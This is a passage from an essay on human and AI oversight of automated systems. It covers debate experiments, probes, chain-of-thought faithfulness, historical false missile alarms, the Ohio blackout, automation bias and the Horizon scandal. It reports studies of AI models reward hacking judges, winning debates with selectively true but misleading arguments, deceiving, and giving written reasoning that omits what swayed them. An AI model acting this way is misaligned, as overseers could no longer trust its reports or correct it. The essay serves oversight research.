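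Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion among participants after the debate did not improve on this. People who were very confident after a debate were right more often, about three quarters of the time.

Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding a debate to an automated system may therefore make it worse. The AI judges had less room to improve than the human judges did. The results do not show that a ministry should prefer human judges on such questions, because most of the larger models were right far more often before any debate than the people were after one.

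Panels of AI judges did not help much. In panels of copies of one model, outvoted judges that were right gave in more often than those that were wrong. The opposite was true in panels of different models, which fits the earlier evidence that copies of a model give poor second opinions.

Judges also respond to the way debaters present their arguments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, bad logic or an early framing of the case. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

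The researchers kept only debates in which these changes swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average effect across unselected debates might be smaller. But training debaters to win also selects for whatever sways judges. The researchers changed only one side at a time, and the effects might partly cancel if both debaters argued this way.

### Debate as a source of training rewards

Developers train many AI systems by rewarding answers that a judge approves. A judge weaker than the system will approve some wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic makes these rewards more accurate. One AI model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second instance of the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

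The researchers tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models. In three pairs, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objection independently. In one of the judge-critic pairs that did not improve, the judge did its own check in 67 to 82 per cent of the cases examined when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when there was one, mostly summarising what the critic had said instead. Five pairs are too few to support a general rule, but an overseer could measure whether a pair meets both conditions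 before relying on a debate. Further rounds after the first objection made no measurable difference.

Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on these rewards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems with known answers. They used the answers to measure the results but not in the debate training. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge approved, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when there was a critic.

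The best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 without one. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The critic also reduced the risk that accuracy would decline later in training, which matters more because a developer without true answers cannot tell when to stop.

The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, critics wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The limit solved this, but it may also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated error. Mathematics was also a favourable subject, because a critic can often point to one wrong line. No experiment of this kind has yet used policy forecasts.

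### True statements that mislead

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Suppose a minister asks whether postponing surgery will keep enough beds free. The correct answer is yes, and both debaters say only true things about beds. If neither mentions that cancer patients are among those who will wait, the minister may think the policy will do no serious harm.

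Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse this possibility mathematically. A debater usually has several true arguments that would win, and it can choose among them to serve some other aim. Rules that allow small inaccuracies give it more freedom. In their model, the effect of these choices can be too small to challenge in any one round but still add up over many. They suggest looking for persistent patterns across rounds, which is more work for the judge.

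This result is about a formal model, and it does not show how often real debaters would behave this way or how much people would be misled. A minister could reduce the risk by asking separately who would be worse off, but would have to think of that question first.

### Forecasts that rest on patterns

Debate works best on claims that break down into parts a person can judge, as some policy forecasts do. Suppose a system forecasts that postponing 1,000 operations will free 2,200 bed-nights. The operations would have used three nights each, or 3,000 in total, but 80 of the patients will return as emergencies and stay ten nights each, using 800. A critic can dispute any of these figures, and a judge can compare them with last year's records.

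But the figure of 80 may come from a neural network trained on millions of admissions, with no chain of argument behind it. The claimant could break the network's calculation into billions of multiplications, and a judge could check any one of them. Such checks would prove only that the network's output is 80, not that 80 patients will return.

Lechner and colleagues argue that AI systems' advantage over people is more likely to come from facts about the world that the systems have learned and people have not. Most theory about debate assumes instead that the advantage comes from doing more computing. People have to check learned regularities against the world, rather than one step at a time as they could with a long calculation.

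Debaters can still turn part of such a forecast into claims about data. The claimant might say that hospitals postponed operations for 4,000 similar patients in past winters, and that 320 of them came back as emergencies. The judge can check this against a random sample of the records. The critic might reply that hospitals had postponed operations only for the healthiest patients, which the judge can also check.

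Debate can therefore catch some errors that consistency tests miss. When the program made nurses appear to increase deaths, a critic could have refuted it by pointing out that officials had sent the nurses to the worst-hit towns. This only works if the critic knows the objection. Two debaters trained on the same data may both be unaware of it, just as nobody in Lem's story knew how the two medicines would interact. If the debaters agree about past winters but disagree about whether the next one will be similar, the judge has no record to look up.

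The judge will therefore sometimes be wrong, and Lechner and colleagues show that a system learning from the verdicts can make many more mistakes as a result. When a system learns from ordinary labelled examples, its error rate can eventually fall to about the rate of wrong labels. With debate, five wrong verdicts can lead to about fifty mistakes on some problems that the system could master after ten if the judge were always right. This is a worst case, and typical problems may be easier. They also found cases in which two opposing debaters cannot learn the right answers at all, although two cooperating debaters could learn them after a few mistakes.

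### What the system has computed and what people would believe

A judge who cannot check a forecast might ask the system what it has found. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, explained why this may fail, using the example of a vault whose camera may show a diamond that is no longer there. Monitoring data can be wrong about hospital beds in the same way.

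Suppose a system receives both the wards' reports of free beds and the nurses' rotas. Officials, who see only the ward reports, train it to answer the question "Does this ward have a bed that a patient can use?" *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the Center's distinction between two ways of answering. A "direct translator" reports what the system has internally represented, and a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the evidence people can see.

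| Situation | Ward report | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beds free, nurses available | Beds free | Yes | Yes |
| Ward full | No beds free | No | No |
| Beds free, no nurses | Beds free | No | Yes |

The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers whenever the report is a good guide to the ward, so training on those cases does not favour either. Cases like the last row favour the simulator, because the officials believe the answer is "yes" and mark it as correct. If 2 per cent of the training cases are like this, the simulator matches every label and the translator matches only 98 per cent of them.

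The officials could correct these labels by visiting the wards, but no visit could check a forecast about pensions in 2056 or the effects of a policy that nobody adopted. Debate may help by showing people evidence they would have missed, which brings their beliefs closer to what the system has computed. But a direct translator would not have helped Lem's advisers, because the regulator had no information about the harm.

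### Reading the internal state

Some researchers try to avoid the question by looking inside the system. A probe is a simple program that uses the numbers inside a running neural network to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) built probes without labels showing which statements were true. Instead, they looked for a pattern that gave opposite values to a statement and its negation. Across six models, the probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

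Other things besides truth reverse when a statement is negated, so a method that looks for this reversal can find the wrong thing. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added the opinion of an invented character called Alice to the text, and the method often found Alice's opinion instead of the right answer. This is close to the Alignment Research Center's worry, since a probe that has found what somebody believes can look as if it has found the truth.

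Probes trained on labelled examples have done better. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers, then tested them on more realistic cases. The probes caught between 95 and 99 per cent of deceptive answers when set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence. If one answer in a thousand were deceptive, about one alarm in eleven would be real.

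In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that Google uses to help detect misuse of its models, but they found that probes effective on short texts could fail on long ones. Detecting a harmful request is also easier than finding out what a system has concluded about next winter, because researchers can label thousands of harmful requests but have no labelled examples of cases in which the system is right and every person is wrong.

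*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes a method in which the developer trains a model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it each time how good the evaluator is. After training, the developer asks for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. This might bring out knowledge that ordinary training leaves unused. But it depends on the model correctly extending the pattern beyond the best evaluator it was trained with, which nobody can check directly.

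### Written reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read this far more easily than the numbers inside a network. But the text may not describe how the system reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". This made the models more likely to choose "A" on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons.

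Newer models that reason at length have the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

Written reasoning is still useful to an overseer as an argument. If a system writes that 320 of 4,000 patients returned as emergencies, the overseer can check the figure whether or not it influenced the forecast. Zhang and colleagues recommend using explanations in this way. When a task is too long to do without writing down intermediate results, the text is also more likely to reflect how the system reached its answer. Even then, a reason the system left out may still have influenced the answer.

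How much a model's written reasoning reveals can also change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, is harder to monitor through its written reasoning. An organisation that relies on this method would have to test it again each time the supplier replaces the model, using cases where the organisation already knows what influenced the answer.

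## People who watch the system and can stop it

Organisations that run monitoring systems usually give somebody the power to overrule or stop those systems. In June 1980, after American computers had twice falsely reported a Soviet missile attack, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown warned President Carter that another false alert was possible. But according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), he also told Carter that "human safeguards" would keep anyone from doing something irreversible.

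Brown had a point, because officers had recognised both alarms as false within minutes. But overseers elsewhere have missed errors despite having as much power and far more time. Whether overseers caught errors seems to have depended mostly on what they could compare the system with.

### False attacks on the screen

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, processed satellite and radar data in Colorado and sent the results to three other command posts. These included one at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, and one in the Pentagon. The system had 84 computers and over ten million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

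On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass attack. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. GAO found that data from a test scenario had got into the live system. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

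Nobody could have detected this error by studying the screens, because the test software simulated a Soviet attack. Agreement between the command posts was not evidence of a real attack, since they all had the same data from NORAD.

The next alarm was easier to recognize as false. At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 of them 18 seconds later. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles and later 220 that had supposedly already landed.

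Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, traced the false alerts to a message that NORAD sent constantly to test its lines. The message had the same form as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip worth less than 50 cents changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the mistake.

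Officers at the command posts gave three reasons for thinking the data was false. The satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and the numbers differed between posts. The last two reasons rely on consistency tests, which would have been useless in November 1979.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had corrected the machine. Podvig (2023) judges the response less favourably in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*. By his reconstruction, NORAD reported all clear at 2.28 and judged the information false at 2.40. Yet at 2.49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference, which led an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. SAC did not end its alert until 2.58. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers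 returned and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. It kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the other command posts had ended their conference.

Podvig blames procedures that assumed an attack could come at any minute. Starting the engines took few resources and was easy to reverse, so it was a reasonable response to weak evidence on 3 June. It is harder to defend on 6 June, when everyone knew the system was producing errors. Podvig adds that if an AI had generated the display, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the AI reached its assessment.

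A false report could also come close to reaching the president before anyone stopped it. According to Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, a call reporting about 250 incoming missiles woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had reported no launches. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

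### Petrov's five missiles

In the American cases the sensors were right, so officers could use them to check the display. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov could not do that when he was on duty at an early-warning centre south of Moscow on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then more, up to five in all. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors.

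Petrov reported a false alarm, though he later told the Associated Press that he had been far from certain (*Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015). He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radar had not confirmed a launch, and he trusted it more than the satellites. He also knew the system unusually well. *Nuclear Near Miss* (Russia Matters, 2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the system's programs, and says the system had gone into service before it was fully ready.

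At first, the lack of radar detections was weak evidence of a false alarm, because the radar could detect missiles only well after their launch. The small number of missiles on the screen was better evidence, but the fault produced a small number partly by luck. If the screen had shown 2,020 missiles, as SAC's had, the same reasoning would have favoured a real attack.

It is also doubtful that Petrov alone prevented a war. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar data before retaliating. Petrov was one check among several, but his judgement was no worse for that. The authorities investigated him afterwards, and he believed they wanted to blame him for flaws in equipment that others had rushed into service. Overseers who expect to be investigated or blamed have less reason to speak up.

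### The alarm that did not sound

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio to eight American states and part of Canada. The Ohio utility FirstEnergy had an alarm program that gave operators visual and audible signals of events on their network, as IT World Canada explains. The program failed at 2.14 in the afternoon, and the operators received no warning of the failure. Over the next hour and a half, three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down without setting off an alarm. The cascade began at about 4.06, when another line failed.

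The operators could have compared their screens with what other people saw. A neighbouring company telephoned at 2.32 about trouble on a line the two companies shared. FirstEnergy's staff looked for an alarm and found none. They did not realise until about 3.40 that the alarm program had stopped working.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that the blackout could have been prevented. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, FirstEnergy could have prevented it by cutting power to part of the Cleveland area. The operators therefore had a way to prevent the blackout and nearly two hours to use it, but they did not know they needed to. They were like the patient Wiener describes, whose muscles work but who cannot sense his own position.

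NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the organisation responsible for the grid's reliability, places responsibility on people and organisations whose decisions had left failures like the alarm processor's possible. It does not count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. For example, somebody could have set up a regular signal to show that the alarm program was running. NORAD's line test was such a signal, but it looked like an attack warning with the numbers left at zero, so a small fault turned it into a false warning of an attack. NORAD later changed the test's format.

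### Reports that nobody believed

In 1981, the KGB ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB also ran a computer model. According to a 1990 report by PFIAB, a board that advised the American president on intelligence, the model was supposed to measure the balance of forces objectively and warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that it might need to strike first. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's finding that the model used more than 40,000 weighted elements.

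KGB officers in London had to watch for unusual numbers of lit windows at night and changes in the price of blood at donor centres, although British donors were not paid. Oleg Gordievsky, an officer there who was secretly working for Britain, later wrote that stations felt "obliged to report alarming information even if they did not believe it" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum).

These officers lived in London and could see for themselves that nobody was preparing for war. But Moscow had asked for indicators rather than their opinion, so their knowledge did not correct the assessment. The stations were all working from similar lists, but an analyst in Moscow could mistake similar reports from several cities for independent confirmation. The absence of an attack could not settle the question either, since the West might only have been waiting.

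For years, most of what outsiders knew about RYAN from the Soviet side came from Gordievsky, but the National Security Archive (2018) has published Soviet documents that support his account. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* notes that historians still disagree about how justified the Soviet fears were.

In the three missile alarms, somebody had information that had not passed through the faulty part of the system, and could tell the people about to act. FirstEnergy's neighbours had such information too, but its operators put more trust in their own alarms, which had stayed silent. A minister with a policy forecast is in a weaker position than any of these overseers, because nobody can observe what would have happened under another policy. The best available comparison is often a second model.

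### Why people follow the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid recommends, or to assume that nothing is wrong when the aid is silent, even when other evidence is available. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested it with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The students had to watch gauges and respond to certain events. Half also had a computer aid that told them when to respond. These students knew the aid was not perfect and the gauges were always right.

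When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had no aid. Both groups had the same gauges, so the aid had made students worse at noticing what the gauges showed. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. These figures cover only the cases in which the aid was wrong, so an aid that is nearly always right may still improve results overall.

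Experience does not seem to solve the problem. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots saw a false engine-fire warning that their other instruments did not support. All of them shut the engine down, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

Advice from language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases with recommendations from an AI. Half the doctors got correct recommendations throughout, and the others got deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average accuracy was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second, even though all the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Because no group worked without AI, the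 study does not show how much of the gap came from errors misleading doctors and how much from the loss of good advice.

### The less practice, the harder the job

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever they could not automate, including taking over when something unusual goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine work, but operators lose their skill when they no longer do the routine work, and they get less practice as the system improves.

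People are also bad at watching for something that rarely happens, so designers add an alarm. Bainbridge asked who would then notice if the alarm stopped working, as one did in Ohio twenty years later. She also saw that if a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person, the person cannot check those decisions step by step and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

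There is now some evidence that doctors lose skill after they start using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

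Overseers may also never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. The questions covered reading code and finding errors in it, which an overseer of AI-written code would have to do.

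The amount of work can make this worse. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Fewer comments need not mean less understanding, but Bodkin et al. also quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They argue that the volume of AI output may cause people to lose control long before any of it is too difficult for an expert to understand.

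### What a veto is worth

Lost skill matters because a veto helps only if the overseer uses it on the right plans. Let b be the share of a system's plans that are harmful, L the loss from a harmful plan and G the gain from a good one. The overseer stops a share h of the harmful plans (the hit rate) and a share f of the good ones (the false-stop rate). Compared with letting everything through, the veto is worth, on average,

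b × h × L − (1 − b) × f × G

per plan. Suppose a good plan gains 1 unit and a harmful one loses 10. The table gives the value of the veto over 100 plans, first for a system with 5 harmful plans in 100 and then for a better system with only 1.

| Harmful plans stopped | Good plans stopped | Value with 5 harmful plans | Value with 1 harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | +20.5 | −3.9 |
| 60% | 2% | +28.1 | +4.0 |
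| 20% | 20% | −9.0 | −17.8 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

An overseer who stops 60 per cent of harmful plans and 10 per cent of good ones is a great help with the first system. With the better system, the same overseer does more harm than good, because there are fewer harmful plans to stop and more good ones to stop by mistake. To break even, the overseer must be 1.9 times as likely to stop a harmful plan as a good one with the first system, and 9.9 times as likely with the better one. If Bainbridge is right, the overseer is meanwhile getting worse at telling harmful plans from good ones.

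Someone who stops plans at random, as Lem's advisers would have had to do in most cases, blocks some good plans and lets some harmful ones through. Random vetoes help only if the system's plans do more harm than good on average, and then it would be better to switch the system off.

In the calculation, stopping a good plan loses its whole benefit. If the overseer can order a second look instead, and this loses only a tenth of the benefit, the veto in the first row is worth about +5 with the better system, provided that the second look always distinguishes good plans from bad ones. This is a reason to give overseers reversible ways to intervene that lose little of a good plan's benefit, such as SAC's order to start the engines.

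### Requiring a person in charge

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that simply require somebody to oversee an algorithm, and objected to them for two reasons. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the job these policies give them. Second, the requirement makes a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person in charge. When something goes wrong, they can blame that person instead of those who chose the algorithm.

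Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before using it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that people do more than correct errors, since they can also explain a decision to whoever it affects, treat them with respect, or slow the process down. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight can be effective if the overseer has enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions.

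These replies do not really justify the policies that Green criticises. Someone who treats a benefits claimant kindly but cannot tell when the algorithm is wrong does not make its decisions any safer. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues list are useful because an agency can check for them. FirstEnergy's operators, for example, would have failed the condition on access to information. But Green's objection is weaker for systems like NORAD's, where the overseers did catch serious errors. The evidence he demands, such as overseers' hit and false-stop rates, would let an agency distinguish these systems from ones where oversight fails.

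The European Union's AI Act takes a middle course. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate to the case, an overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
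- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

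These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as managing power grids and deciding on public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act does not cover military systems, and a model that only advises ministers on tax policy would probably not count as high-risk.

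Article 14 addresses some of Green's concerns by making the designer partly responsible for whether oversight is possible. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that the article does not specify well how much the overseer must understand. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since the pilots knew what they ought to do about a doubtful fire warning and still shut down the engine.

### Giving the overseer a better chance

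After 1980, NORAD installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and SAC's duty officers received orders that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's report with data straight from the sensors before alerting the crews. The Soviet Union apparently made a similar change after Petrov's alarm. According to Forden and colleagues, from 1984 it kept a backup satellite in a different orbit, so that sunlight could not cause false alarms in both at once. Each change gave the overseer information that the old fault could not corrupt. For a hospital forecast, the equivalent might be to have someone phone ten randomly chosen wards and ask how many beds they can really use.

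Overseers also need practice with errors, but a good system makes few of them. Airport security services deal with this by inserting pictures of imaginary weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

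Planted errors also measure the hit rate. If an overseer catches 30 out of 50, the rate is about 60 per cent, give or take 14 points. A ministry could plant a double-counted patient or a price from the wrong year in some of its forecasts. The test would leave out harms that nobody knows how to plant, so the measured rate would probably be too high. Testers must also make sure that nobody acts on a planted error. In November 1979, a test reached NORAD's live system and appeared as an attack. NORAD afterwards moved its testing to a separate site at a cost of $16 million.

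More time helps if the overseer uses it to check the system. The Soviet satellites were supposed to extend the leaders' warning time from about 15 minutes to 30, enough for other sensors to confirm or refute a report. FirstEnergy's operators had much longer but had no reason to start checking.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether the people responsible for AI research understand it. In a "comprehension audit", independent experts choose and study a piece of work, then spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the team that approved it. The team may use AI to find and display the work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to explain what the team did and why, and the auditors look for evidence that the team understood this when it approved the work. If the team fails, the company must pause the release of anything that depends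 on the work until the team has filled the gaps in its understanding. Repeated failures lead to stricter measures, but individuals should not face discipline for a poor result.

The audits are meant to detect a general loss of understanding rather than every gap. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.75¹⁷ is less than 0.01. If only 5 per cent would fail, 90 audits are needed for the same chance. The audits might also change behaviour, since Mosier and colleagues found in 1996 that people check automated advice more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions.

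Nobody has yet shown that such audits prevent errors. They also do not require anyone to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the field already understands, so the most opaque part of the system stays opaque. But they could work for other monitoring systems, perhaps better for those that use less machine learning. An examiner who had asked the officials in the West Coast rail case whether their model's figures included inflation might have saved taxpayers £50 million.

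## Institutions that keep the system accountable

The officials in the West Coast rail case re-examined their model because Virgin took them to court. Few people harmed by a computer system can afford a lawsuit like that, so whether anyone is held responsible for the error depends largely on rules that already exist. Accountability here means that somebody has a duty to explain what the system did, the people it affects have a right to challenge it, and those responsible for errors face consequences. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it in much the same way in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007).

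Accountability does not require anyone to understand the whole system, but it can fail even when the system does something as simple as adding up a post office's takings.

### Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. Subpostmasters ran most of these branches under contract, and the Post Office made them pay for shortfalls in their accounts.

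A bug at Dalmellington in Scotland shows how a software fault could look like missing money. In 2015, someone recording an £8,000 cash transfer there pressed Enter several times because the screen did not respond, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The accounts then showed £24,000 more than the branch had received, so a cash count would come up £24,000 short.

Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports evidence that the Post Office knew of bugs that a subpostmaster could not have noticed, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2010, notes of a meeting between the two companies recorded that one bug might affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. That November a judge jailed Seema Misra, a pregnant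 subpostmistress, for stealing £74,000 that she had not taken.

The Post Office secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, or about 47 a year. A very rare fault could have produced that many false accusations. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and one balance in 10,000 shows a false shortfall. The computer would be right 99.99 per cent of the time but still produce 52 false shortfalls a year. As with the missile alarm, high overall accuracy was a poor guide to the cases that mattered, in this instance those that reached court.

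The errors came out mainly through people the Post Office did not control. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* says the magazine told the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and that the Post Office later spent more than £100 million of public money fighting them in court. In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 subpostmasters, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that software errors could have caused the shortfalls. In 2024, after a television drama made the scandal famous, Parliament passed a law to overturn the convictions. The law covered about 900 convictions, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends 'inappropriate and harmful' position on Capture appeals*, partly because other authorities had also prosecuted subpostmasters.

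Consequences for those responsible have come more slowly, and a police investigation continues. The solicitors' regulator has referred the Post Office's former chief lawyer to a tribunal for allegedly failing to co-operate with the public inquiry, not for her part in the litigation. In 2026 the Post Office was still contesting appeals by people it had prosecuted on evidence from older systems, including Capture.

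### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, anyone using a computer's output as evidence in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the result. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this rule because it considered it useless. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the change.

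The barrister Stephen Mason, in *Evidence from computers*, argues that the legal presumption that computers work correctly reversed the burden of proof in practice. A subpostmaster had to produce evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that would have shown it. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal* says this hurdle was usually insurmountable.

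It is less clear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone cited the presumption. The Ministry of Justice, quoted by the computing society BCS, blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says a different presumption would not prevent such failures.

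The ministry is right that concealment can defeat almost any rule, and the old requirement to prove reliability was fairly easy to meet. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the shop's tills had been working, and a Fujitsu engineer did give evidence for Horizon at Misra's trial. But the requirement at least made prosecutors put forward a claim that the defence could test, whereas the presumption lets them say nothing about reliability.

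In January 2025 the UK government opened a review, set out in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The review closed that April with a promise to publish a summary of the responses, but the government's website still showed no outcome after the Starmer government had left office in 2026. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring the old rule, then withdrew her amendment in the hope of a government alternative (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). By March, ministers had offered a change through the rules of court procedure. Peers welcomed it, but one complained that it left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable" (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and Baroness Kidron called it a quick fix.

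### A rule that anyone could follow

Simple systems can also fail. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as what they earned each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits. The program averages her annual income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight, so it flags $13,000 as unreported income from her time on benefits. The government then sends her a bill unless she can find her old payslips.

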